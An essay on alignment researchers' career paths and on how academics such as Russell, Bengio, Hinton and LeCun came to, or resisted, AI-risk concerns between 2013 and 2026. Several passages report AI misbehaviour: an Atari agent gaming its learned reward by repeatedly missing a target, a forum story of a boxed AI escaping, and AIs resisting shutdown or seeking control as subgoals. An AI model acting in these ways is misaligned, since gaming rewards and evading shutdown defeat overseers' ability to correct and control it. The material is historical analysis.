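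Leike learned a lot from Hutter, and in 2018 he still considered the doctorate a very good decision. By December 2019 he was leading a team at DeepMind, and in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) he recalled the mistake of getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but tell you less about real AI systems. Meanwhile, deep learning had produced programs that played Atari games and Go, and Leike became convinced that this was the kind of AI to work on. Theorists could prove very little about such systems, so his tools were of limited use. After six months as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined DeepMind and turned to experiments.

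Krueger's supervisors worked further from alignment but closer to deep learning, the technology that succeeded. He wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he had gone into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk. According to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*, he did his graduate work in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. They could teach him deep learning, and other universities respected them. But Krueger said in 2022 that graduate school had been tough because the people around him didn't really understand or care about the risks. He advised students with the same concerns to coordinate so that several would attend the same university.

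Alex Turner had plenty of freedom during his doctorate but struggled to use it well. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he was proud of what he had done but thought he had made many profound mistakes over four years. One was to let social dynamics distract him, such as by trying to "catch up" to other thinkers. His research was on how to stop AI systems from causing unnecessary side effects. In 2024 he fondly remembered being free to steer this research, but found the uses he had suggested for it quaint, because he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and simulated games rather than from learning language, as it did.

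People disagree about whether a doctorate teaches researchers to choose better problems. In the discussion *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, one participant thought the effect depended entirely on the adviser's availability and taste in problems. Another was about 95% sure that a PhD at Berkeley would improve a new graduate's taste at least a little. Students there could also learn from one another, and from trying many projects quickly and seeing how they turned out. Both participants were guessing, and a small improvement might not justify the time, which Leike put at five or six years in the United States and three or four in Europe, where students usually need a master's degree first.

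Pay and stress are also reasons not to do a doctorate. Rogers-Smith estimated that an engineer would probably earn more than $100,000 a year. He warned that doing a doctorate can make people miserable, especially those who need structure, because it offers a lot of freedom but sometimes little support or feedback. Like Leike, he advised looking for a supervisor who has time for students, who is often not the most famous one.

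### Mainstream machine learning first

Leike thought that anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for AI safety, because the two use the same tools. He advised people to switch once they were confident in their skills, perhaps late in a doctorate or after it. In his experience, people were usually in too much of a hurry to switch.

Later that year, Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer*, interviewed two people who had left doctorates to become engineers. Catherine Olsson was at Google Brain, a general machine-learning laboratory. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a Stanford PhD that might have taken six years, prepared for six weeks, and got a job at OpenAI without first working at a laboratory like Google Brain. By 2023, Ngo was recommending 2022 papers on which Olsson and Ziegler were the first authors. Engineers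 could evidently go on to lead research, but two examples picked by an interviewer can't show how often this happens.

A large company can teach programming and experimental work very well. At DeepMind, Leike sat opposite two famous professors and could ask them questions. A job at a large company also gives a newcomer credibility, and leads to other well-paid jobs if alignment doesn't work out. But an engineer usually works on projects someone else chose. Rogers-Smith noted that engineers get less time for research than PhD students, and that most people who choose and lead projects have doctorates.

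The tests people recommended for this career measured different things. Dario Amodei of OpenAI suggested implementing the models in recent papers to see how quickly you can do it and whether you enjoy it. Leike cared more about whether people find themselves thinking in their spare time about questions nobody can answer. A newcomer could pass Amodei's test and fail Leike's. Leike's matters more in a field without experts to choose the questions.

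| | Alone or at a small nonprofit | Doctorate in another specialty | Mainstream machine learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Help from colleagues, if there are any | Research skills, but little about which alignment problems matter | Programming and experiments, with less practice at choosing problems |
| Judging the work | Other alignment researchers, who often disagree | Supervisors and referees, by the older field's standards | Colleagues and experimental results |
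| Vouching | Mostly to funders who share the concern | A degree, papers and references | Experience at a well-known company |
| Showing that a career is possible | Very few early examples | Professors, but not of alignment | Well-paid engineers and researchers, but seldom in alignment |
| Main cost | Isolation, and little to show if the work fails | Three to six years, and pressure to publish | Delay, and the risk of never switching |
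| Example | Wentworth | Leike, Krueger | Olsson |

### Choosing problems and getting feedback

Leike, Krueger and Turner all had supervisors, but no supervisor could have told them reliably which problems would matter in ten years. Ngo suggested that people might eventually recognise their own best problem by their frustration that everyone else is missing the point. His was finding the best argument that AGI would be misaligned. But a few top researchers who read his draft said they had never felt this frustration, so its absence doesn't mean much.

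Experiments can supply some of the feedback that a mentor would otherwise give. In an early example, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues tested a method for teaching AI systems goals that are hard to put into words. In one test, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices and rewarded the robot accordingly. The robot eventually learned to do backflips from these rewards, although nobody had written down what a backflip was.

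The failures were just as easy to see, even for people who weren't experts on alignment. When people stopped giving feedback during training, the robot could start moving in ways the network had not been trained to evaluate, and the network would reward some very odd behaviour. Leike described a similar failure in an Atari game where the player scores by shooting spiders. The AI learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The network rewarded each shot as if it had hit, so the AI could miss the same spider indefinitely and keep collecting rewards.

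Christiano told TIME that he had spent four years on such work, despite being better suited to theory, partly because hardly anyone had developed it. AI companies now widely use the method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo went further and told junior researchers to assume that their conceptual work was useless until they had turned it into code or proofs, though he made an exception for some work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. But experiments can only test whether a method works on today's systems, not whether those systems resemble the dangerous ones, the question that led Leike to choose theory in 2012.

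Feedback from people was harder to get. Shah (a research scientist at DeepMind and editor of the Alignment Newsletter, according to TalkRL) had tried to give at least ten minutes to everyone who emailed him with questions. He doubted he could keep this up, and published his usual answers as *FAQ* (Shah, 2021). Rogers-Smith advised newcomers to ask researchers whether they were on track, and to make it easy for the researchers to say no. Newcomers could explain, for example, how much it would help them to know early that they should do something else.

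Newcomers can struggle even with a mentor. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a poor start in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The author had applied to work with any mentor who might accept him, and wasn't very excited about the work he ended up with. He began without a project, was reluctant to push things forward alone, and spent time on his weak mathematics instead of using his strength in engineering. He got little done. His next plan, to study the internal workings of neural networks, didn't go that well either. Few people publish accounts like this, so it's unclear how typical his experience was.

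### Missing jobs, missing mentors and stigma

When Leike applied to DeepMind, its technical safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him. In 2018 he said the team wanted to hire more people but couldn't find enough who both had the training and cared about safety. He thought the shortage of people was much worse than the shortage of money. In May 2023 Ngo wrote that alignment was "mentorship-constrained" and that most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on it. He therefore told beginners to find the best mentor they could, even in another field.

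The need for mentors had already been Krueger's main argument for becoming a professor. In *AI x-risk reduction* (March 2021), written soon after he got a tenure-track post at Cambridge, he guessed that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. His estimate for academics works out to two a year, the same rate as in the first row of the mentor-growth table, where the field grows by 24% a year. At his estimate for industry, with everything else the same, it would grow by about 11%.

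His estimate for academia looks realistic. Trazzi reported in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (January 2023) that Krueger had seven PhD students. If each takes three and a half years to finish, two graduate each year. Krueger later moved to the University of Montreal and is now also a mentor at MATS. The comparison with industry, though, assumes that graduates of both are equally likely to become mentors, and he had no evidence for that.

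Shah disagreed at the time. He expected the field to grow more through good research that gave other people problems to work on, partly because students could get mentorship from ordinary PhD programmes. If he was right, a single paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might add more to the field's growth than several professors. The two views are partly compatible, because a student in an ordinary programme still needs an alignment problem to work on and a supervisor who will allow it.

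Krueger told Trazzi that he had no research agenda, a term he found grandiose. He had gathered talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the risks, and he let them pursue their own ideas. This is a sensible way to run a group if the supervisor doesn't know which problems matter. It also fits the study of prizewinning scientists' students, in which the most successful students worked on their own topics. But it depends on finding students who are already good at choosing problems, the skill that new entrants to the field most lack.

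The lack of existing jobs was also an opportunity. A friend of Ngo's had worked at four top alignment organisations, each time in a job that did not exist until she suggested that the organisation hire someone with her skills. He concluded that when nobody was doing something obviously useful, it was usually because nobody had got around to it. He also listed about two dozen AI governance topics that had no world expert on how they applied to AGI, and thought a complete beginner might add something new to one of them within six months. Leike likewise saw plenty of easy problems for the first people to arrive, though he complained that there was far too much work for so few people.

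Some early entrants created institutions. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind when The Inside View interviewed her in January 2023, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which made the field's first large round of grants. But people who asked for a job and didn't get one, or who started an organisation that failed, are less likely to appear in career advice.

Early entrants also faced the subject's poor reputation among academics. Christiano thought that in 2012 it made sense to work on alignment only if you were obsessed with humanity's long-term future, unusually excited about AI, or something similar. Leike disliked the name "AI safety" because it seemed to imply that other AI research was unsafe. Krueger believed that many academics saw people with jobs at large companies as sell-outs, so he expected to be more persuasive as a professor. Christiano also saw a need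 for people the public would not see as partisans of the AI companies.

Krueger told Trazzi that people worried about existential risk and people in machine learning did not understand each other. His example was a story that circulates on LessWrong, an internet forum where much early discussion of alignment took place. In the story, an AI allowed to answer only one yes-or-no question a day notices tiny rounding errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and finds a way to escape. Krueger doubted the story and wasn't sure how many people believed it, but he wanted to test how much a system can infer about the world from very limited data. Someone who had learned only from the forum might not have thought of an experiment, and a machine learning researcher unfamiliar with these discussions might never have taken the question seriously.

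### Learning the craft first

Many of these researchers advised beginners to learn to do research under a good supervisor, whatever the subject. Others feared that people who did so would never come back to alignment. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, expressed both views in an email published as *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned* (2018).

Critch was less afraid that such people would speed up AI than that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their ordinary AI research made AI safer. Companies and universities would then fill up with people who were concerned about safety but did nothing relevant to it, and everyone else would feel safer than they should. He had seen this among environmentalists who studied the roots of some arbitrary tree and said they were working on climate change. He contrasted them with scientists who had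 estimated their chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air.

His solution was to be honest that the early years are for learning. He told beginners to go to a good graduate school for AI and learn whatever helped them personally to understand safety, without claiming that it contributed anything. Once they knew enough to contribute, they should start asking whether their work was useful to anyone else. One reader objected that people who mostly absorb knowledge get no practice producing it. This reader had met students who learned brilliantly but were lost when they faced a problem nobody had written about. Another doubted that ordinary AI research and safety research were so easy to separate. For instance, a system that learns from fewer examples is more capable, but it might also learn human values more reliably.

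Leike thought people worried too much about contributing to AI's capabilities and should concentrate on their skills. Rogers-Smith gave beginners similar advice, telling them to choose a topic that interested their supervisor and not to worry about whether it helped with alignment. But he worried that a couple of years later people might not switch to more valuable work, because it is easy to convince yourself that what you are doing already helps. He thought this could happen even at companies that claimed to focus on safety.

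Leike's doctorate is evidence for both sides. He learned to do research and went on to lead alignment at OpenAI, as 80,000 Hours recounted in 2023. But although he had picked AIXI because it was relevant to AGI, the demands of publishing still drew him into details that turned out not to matter much. Krueger argued in 2022 that the incentives outside universities were not great either, because online forums had no settled standards of rigour, and fashion and personality could determine which research people admired. Turner's attempts to catch up to other thinkers suggest that a student can feel such pressure inside a university too.

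The disagreement depends mainly on how many people who train in another specialty would later switch to alignment, and nobody seems to have counted. Leike, Christiano and Krueger all trained in other specialties before working on alignment, but we know their stories because they made the switch. A researcher who planned in 2015 to move into alignment but is still improving image recognition has little reason to write about it.

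### How the advice has changed

Advice to learn the craft first has come with more conditions as AI has advanced. In 2018 Leike was content for people to finish a doctorate on something else. In 2022 Rogers-Smith wrote that a PhD looked like a poor choice if AGI was five years away, since the student probably wouldn't do useful work in time, but that this mattered less if AGI was 15 years away. In 2023 Ngo still recommended mentors from outside alignment, but he told students to make sure the mentor would be excited about supervising work relevant to alignment. He also thought people from mathematics and physics spent too long on preparation, because deep learning was shallow enough that they could start research with first-year university mathematics and good programming skills.

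By then the job market had changed too. Leike had worried about a lack of qualified applicants, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide still online in 2026 although parts of it date from 2023, says that jobs are hard to get because there aren't enough managers. The guide still reports that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, but also that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It warns newcomers that whatever they work on, they will probably find someone who thinks it is useless.

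Krueger's views have moved furthest from the academic route. In 2021 he thought academia was clearly the better choice unless AGI was likely within five to ten years. A reader asked whether the threshold should be more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD. In 2026 he told the podcast For Humanity that there were less than five years left to change course and that research alone would not be enough. By then he had founded a nonprofit, Evitable, and become a public advocate. He had already written in 2021 that radical political measures were probably necessary and that his own technical work would make little difference, so this was not a complete reversal. If he is right about the time left, a student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help, and anyone counting on that student as a future mentor will also be too late.

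## How established academics took up alignment, 2013 to 2026

Early alignment researchers mostly told their stories from memory, but established academics left slides, open letters, grant announcements and interviews. These documents record two changes that people often treat as one. First, many academics came to accept alignment as a research topic, and some of them started working on it. Second, some came to believe that AI might cause human extinction. Researchers can work on alignment for years without believing this, and someone who does believe it may turn to advocacy without ever writing an alignment paper. The two changes also happened at somewhat different times.

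### Russell speaks out, 2013–14

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the subject earlier than almost any other leading AI academic. In August 2013 he chaired a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. In his slides, *The Future of AI* (2013), he asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last.

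The IJCAI 2013 panel was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and some of the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), an account by Joanna Bryson, a panellist from the University of Bath, describes a full hall and an intense but cordial argument over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. One optimist said that disasters destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson replied that groups are getting bigger. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. Russell wanted AI researchers to think ahead, as scientists working on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists had.

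The AI researchers who filled the hall were curious, but they did not necessarily agree with Russell. In spring 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, timed to a Hollywood film about AI. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the risks outside a few nonprofit institutes, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

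David Krueger saw the reaction from inside one of the main deep-learning groups, in Montreal, where he went in 2013 to study under Yoshua Bengio. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (Krueger, 2026), he recalls expecting that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, would look forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't have thought about it. He found that most hadn't. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

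Indifference turned to hostility in 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attracted wide press coverage. According to Krueger, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation and discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio blamed the worries on people reading too much science fiction. Russell's support made less difference than his reputation might suggest, because many deep-learning researchers didn't regard him as a leader of their field and associated him with an older kind of AI that their methods were replacing.

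Krueger is a committed advocate describing people who disagreed with him, so he may exaggerate how badly they argued. But Bengio has since confirmed Krueger's main point in his own case, writing in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that he had ignored the possible misuse of his research for most of his career and had been wrong to do so.

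### The 2015 letter and grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. To encourage candid discussion, the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). The participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes all three founders of DeepMind and the presidents of two major AI associations, but not Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio or Yann LeCun, the three best-known leaders of deep learning. Several PhD students attended, including Paul Christiano, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt, who all went on to work on AI safety.

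An open letter followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) names Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the prominent signatories. In a LessWrong discussion of the letter, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a commenter was impressed that the organisers had got all three. The commenter had asked Bengio about the ethics of machine learning at a conference in 2014, and Bengio had asked if the commenter was a reporter.

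Signing the letter committed them to very little. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", said that AI systems must do what people want, and recommended work in economics and law as well as computer science. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. An attached document on research priorities went further, warning that a system trying to complete a task might treat avoiding shutdown as a "natural subgoal", because it can't finish the task once switched off.

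Signing the letter could mean little. Bengio signed it, but at about this time he played down the fears on Radio Canada, then sent his research group the interview and an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread grew to 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. Krueger reproduces his opening reply in the memoir, so here his account doesn't depend on memory. He wrote that the research document lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to gain wider support. He also thought that the study of risks from advanced AI was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field.

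The letter brought in money. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Elon Musk as saying he was giving $10 million because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important. The Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 proposals and chose 37. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes these as the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the $6 million Musk had provided for the round, because otherwise several promising projects would have gone unfunded.

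Many of the recipients stayed close to their existing research. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, got a grant to study how a learning system can detect a situation its designers never anticipated. He told Kumar that early AI research had dealt with problems such as chess, in which the program has all the relevant information, and that researchers had later used probability to handle uncertainties they could list in advance. He now wanted systems that behave cautiously in situations nobody has listed. This was a new question, but an expert in machine learning could study it with familiar methods and avoid most of the penalty that researchers usually face when they change topic.

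The grant round showed that established academics would apply for alignment money, but deep learning, which was about to dominate AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winning projects. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because applicants had to write long proposals for modest sums and keep overheads below 15%, and were encouraged to ask for less than $100,000. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between application stages, though Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask the applicants why.

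### A respectable minority interest, 2016–19

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that put the subject into machine-learning terms, came partly out of this effort. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications. The same year, Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Alignment now had a center at a leading university, with a steady supply of graduate students whom Russell could supervise himself. Frickel and Gross thought movements needed such a supply. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger follow-up conference at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) described as a meeting of AI leaders.

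Krueger noticed that people had become polite about his work. When strangers at conferences asked what he did, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They said that was cool and described their own work in computer vision or some other specialty. If he asked whether they worried about the risk, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and hoping he would change the subject.

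Bengio had stopped dismissing the subject and now thought a few people should work on it, though he considered other problems more pressing. In 2019 he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication. He later wrote that he understood the argument about misaligned AI intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant" for his own career. He still expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he reasonably inferred that it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

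The risks were also easy to dismiss because the systems were so weak. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Nicholas Carlini, who represented Google in discussions of the model, argued that such caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that he still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but that he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 did no damage because it was not very capable, and he had taken this as a reason not to worry about later models.

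### Alignment becomes useful, 2020–22

GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks but often didn't do what its user asked. Its developers had trained it to predict the next word in internet text, so it might follow a question with more questions, as some web pages do. Getting good answers from it took skill. An academic who had never thought about superintelligence could see that users couldn't reliably get the model to use the abilities it had.

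OpenAI dealt with this by adapting the method that Christiano, Leike and their colleagues had used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Its researchers first trained GPT-3 on good answers written by people. They then applied the earlier method, with people ranking the model's answers instead of choosing between video clips. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so an alignment method had improved the product more than making the model 100 times larger.

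Krueger says the surge of academic interest began in 2020, once the problem had become obvious and commercially valuable. Students often wanted to work on alignment before their professors did, and at every conference he met several students whose professors had told them it was a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem but not an existential risk.

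This kind of alignment was narrower than what MIRI had in mind. A company needs its model to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing mistakes, whereas people who fear extinction need to know that a system much more capable than its overseers will still do what they want. Krueger thought the popular methods did little to establish this, because a reward based on people's approval can teach a model only what people can judge. The field had gained many researchers who could train newcomers to run experiments on language models, but fewer who could help with the original problem.

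Krueger recalls that in 2021 professors who had been in AI as long as he had, or longer, began asking him what to do about the risk of extinction, and that these conversations became common in 2022. His memoir is the only evidence for them, and people who were worried would naturally have gone to him. But in April 2023 he complained in *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) that many AI researchers still played down the danger. If both accounts are accurate, many researchers had started to worry before the public heard from Bengio and Hinton, but they were probably still a minority.

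### Bengio and Hinton change their minds, 2023

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. He found some and concluded that it was still far from the deliberate reasoning he had been trying to build into neural networks. But over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed much. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply what these models still lacked. If they were already so close to human-level AI without it, human-level AI could come much sooner than he had thought. He had expected it to take decades to centuries, but now estimated five to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

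A new forecast of when human-level AI will arrive could greatly raise someone's estimate of the risk, even without new arguments about why AI is dangerous. Suppose someone thought in 2019 that human-level AI had a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it did, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These 2019 numbers are illustrative, not Bengio's own. The chance of a catastrophe by this route was then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the chance of arrival rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the result is 9%, or 18 times as much. That is above the 1% chance of something going really badly that Bengio later said, on Wiblin's podcast, was already unacceptable to him.

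Bengio signed an open letter in March asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He wrote that this was difficult to accept because it meant questioning the value of his own work, and that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He suggested that many researchers avoid the conclusion because it is painful. That may be true, but people can also be drawn to a view because it makes their own role seem important. Bengio admitted that his own judgement was probably biased too.

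Hinton had been worried much longer, but about political systems using AI to terrorise people. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), quoted in New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), describes a conversation with Bostrom at the Royal Society in which Hinton called himself hopeless about this and said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He carried on with his research anyway. When people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead when they see something technically sweet. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he had stopped saying this by May 2023 and that the latest language models, especially GPT-4, had changed his mind.

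That month he announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely. The MilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) quotes him saying that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new estimate as five to 20 years, the same range as Bengio's. He had long assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but he now suspected that they already learned in a better way than brains do.

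Hinton explained why at a conference two days after the news broke, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Many copies of a digital model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, all the others can have it immediately. A person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching. He also feared that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon discover that gaining control helps with almost any goal. That August, Bengio repeated the point about copying, credited Hinton with explaining it well, and added that speech conveys only about 39 bits a second.

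On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, who had proposed the idea, told Canadian MPs that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in AI, and that researchers had feared for their careers if they talked about it. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the statement, including Hinton and Bengio. The signatories include professors from many specialties, as well as Krueger, Krakovna and others who had worked on safety for years.

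The wording of the 2023 statement was far stronger than in 2015, but it could still be misunderstood. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then wrote two days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI deserved the same serious attention as pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. Most signatories probably did believe the statement as written, but the number of signatures is an imperfect measure of how many people did.

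### From warnings to institutions, 2023–26

After a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments made Bengio chair of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on risks from advanced AI for them. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction can still contribute, because the report also covers nearer risks such as cyberattacks and fraud. The report has probably brought more established academics into regular contact with the field than any earlier project, though contributing to a review is a much smaller commitment than moving a laboratory into alignment.

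Bengio changed his own research too. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action was likely to cause harm, and block it if the risk was too high. One of the world's most cited computer scientists was now choosing alignment problems and hiring people to work on them, which hardly any newcomer in 2013 could have hoped for. He is still fairly new to the subject, and his approach could turn out to be wrong.

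Public money also became available to academics with no connection to the early community. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million. A professor could now apply for government funding for alignment research much as for any other subject. This makes the choice to work on alignment easier to defend to a university department. Reviewers for such programmes are also likely to include other academics.

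Bengio and Hinton have not become less worried. After Hinton briefed US senators in September 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his warning that AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended any harm. In November he told Kennedy that people were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). He was pleased that the AI company Anthropic was warning about its own technology. The same month, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) reported that Bengio feared society wasn't ready.

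### Those who were not persuaded

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and signed the 2015 letter. But he didn't sign the 2023 statement, and he has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence nonsense. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) calls LeCun a friend and mentions their many debates.

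LeCun's best argument is that nobody can make human-level AI safe without at least a rough design for it. He thinks that models trained mainly on text lack the understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and ability to plan that even a cat has, so human-level systems will have to work differently. On this view, working on their safety now is like trying to make jet airliners safe before anyone has invented the jet engine. Engineers made jets reliable by building them, testing them and fixing what went wrong. Bengio himself held a similar view in 2019. Language models have improved enormously since then, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a later design could still replace them. A bigger problem for the argument is that fixing faults after they appear only works if the early failures are survivable.

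He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. People compete for status because they evolved as social animals, and in his view engineers can give machines goals and built-in limits that make them submissive. Bryson had made a related recommendation at the 2013 panel, that designers shouldn't make AI sensitive to social status. But the worry about subgoals doesn't require a wish to dominate, since a system could seek control because it helps finish a task. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can specify goals and limits well enough, and LeCun is confident that they can. In late 2025 he acted on his view of language models by announcing that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build AI with a better model of the physical world.

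In 2015 Andrew Ng, a Stanford machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, compared the fear of evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point then was mainly about timing, but his later arguments depend less on forecasts. In 2023 he said he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction and complained that the arguments for it were too vague to test. When he opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. An electric motor can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thought governments should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. In early 2025 he urged people to say "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety".

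Ng's argument works well for tools that do only what their users direct, but less well for an agent that chooses its own steps, because such an agent may itself be dangerous, whatever its owner uses it for. He also worries that exaggerated fears will lead to rules that large companies can afford and open-source developers can't. This is a serious objection to some policies, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

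Other critics care more about the harm AI already does, such as discrimination. They complain that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from it, and their complaints grew louder after the open letters of 2023. Bengio answers a similar objection in his 2024 essay. He also responds to claims that human-level AI is far off, that existing laws are enough, and that worrying about extinction is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. He replies to the last claim that the chance isn't tiny. Someone who puts it at one in a million could accept all his reasoning about the stakes and still spend the money on today's problems.

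### Five explanations and the timing

At least five things could have brought established academics into the field or changed their beliefs. Each would have affected particular people at a particular time.

| Explanation | When interest should rise | Who should respond most |
|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | After influential works such as Bostrom's in 2014 and Russell's in 2019 | People who read them closely |
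| Respected peers | After Russell spoke out, after the 2015 letter, and after Bengio and Hinton spoke out in 2023 | People who admire those peers |
| Money | After grants begin, with a fall when they end | People who need funding |
| Practical use | From 2020, as companies tried to make language models follow instructions | People who build or study language models, whatever they think of extinction |
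| Alarm at capabilities | After GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | People who had expected progress to be slow |

The timing suggests that better arguments were not the main reason Hinton and Bengio changed course in 2023. Hinton's warning about subgoals closely resembles the passage in the research document that accompanied the letter he signed in 2015. Bengio understood Russell's reasoning in 2019 but kept working as before. The main change by 2023 was in the models. But the earlier arguments may still have been necessary, since a researcher who had never heard of the alignment problem might have seen GPT-4 only as an impressive product. Hinton also found the point about digital copies persuasive partly because he had not seriously considered it before.

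Endorsement by peers seems to have worked mainly by making the subject respectable. Musk gave money because well-known researchers had signed a letter, nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and by 2016 people were politer to Krueger. Russell's earlier statements had less effect, perhaps because deep-learning researchers didn't consider him a peer. Peer endorsement can't explain the surge in 2020, since no comparable figure had just changed his mind. When Bengio and Hinton spoke out three years later, they probably made it much easier for others to admit their concerns, and by signing together they removed some of the stigma that Krueger described to the MPs.

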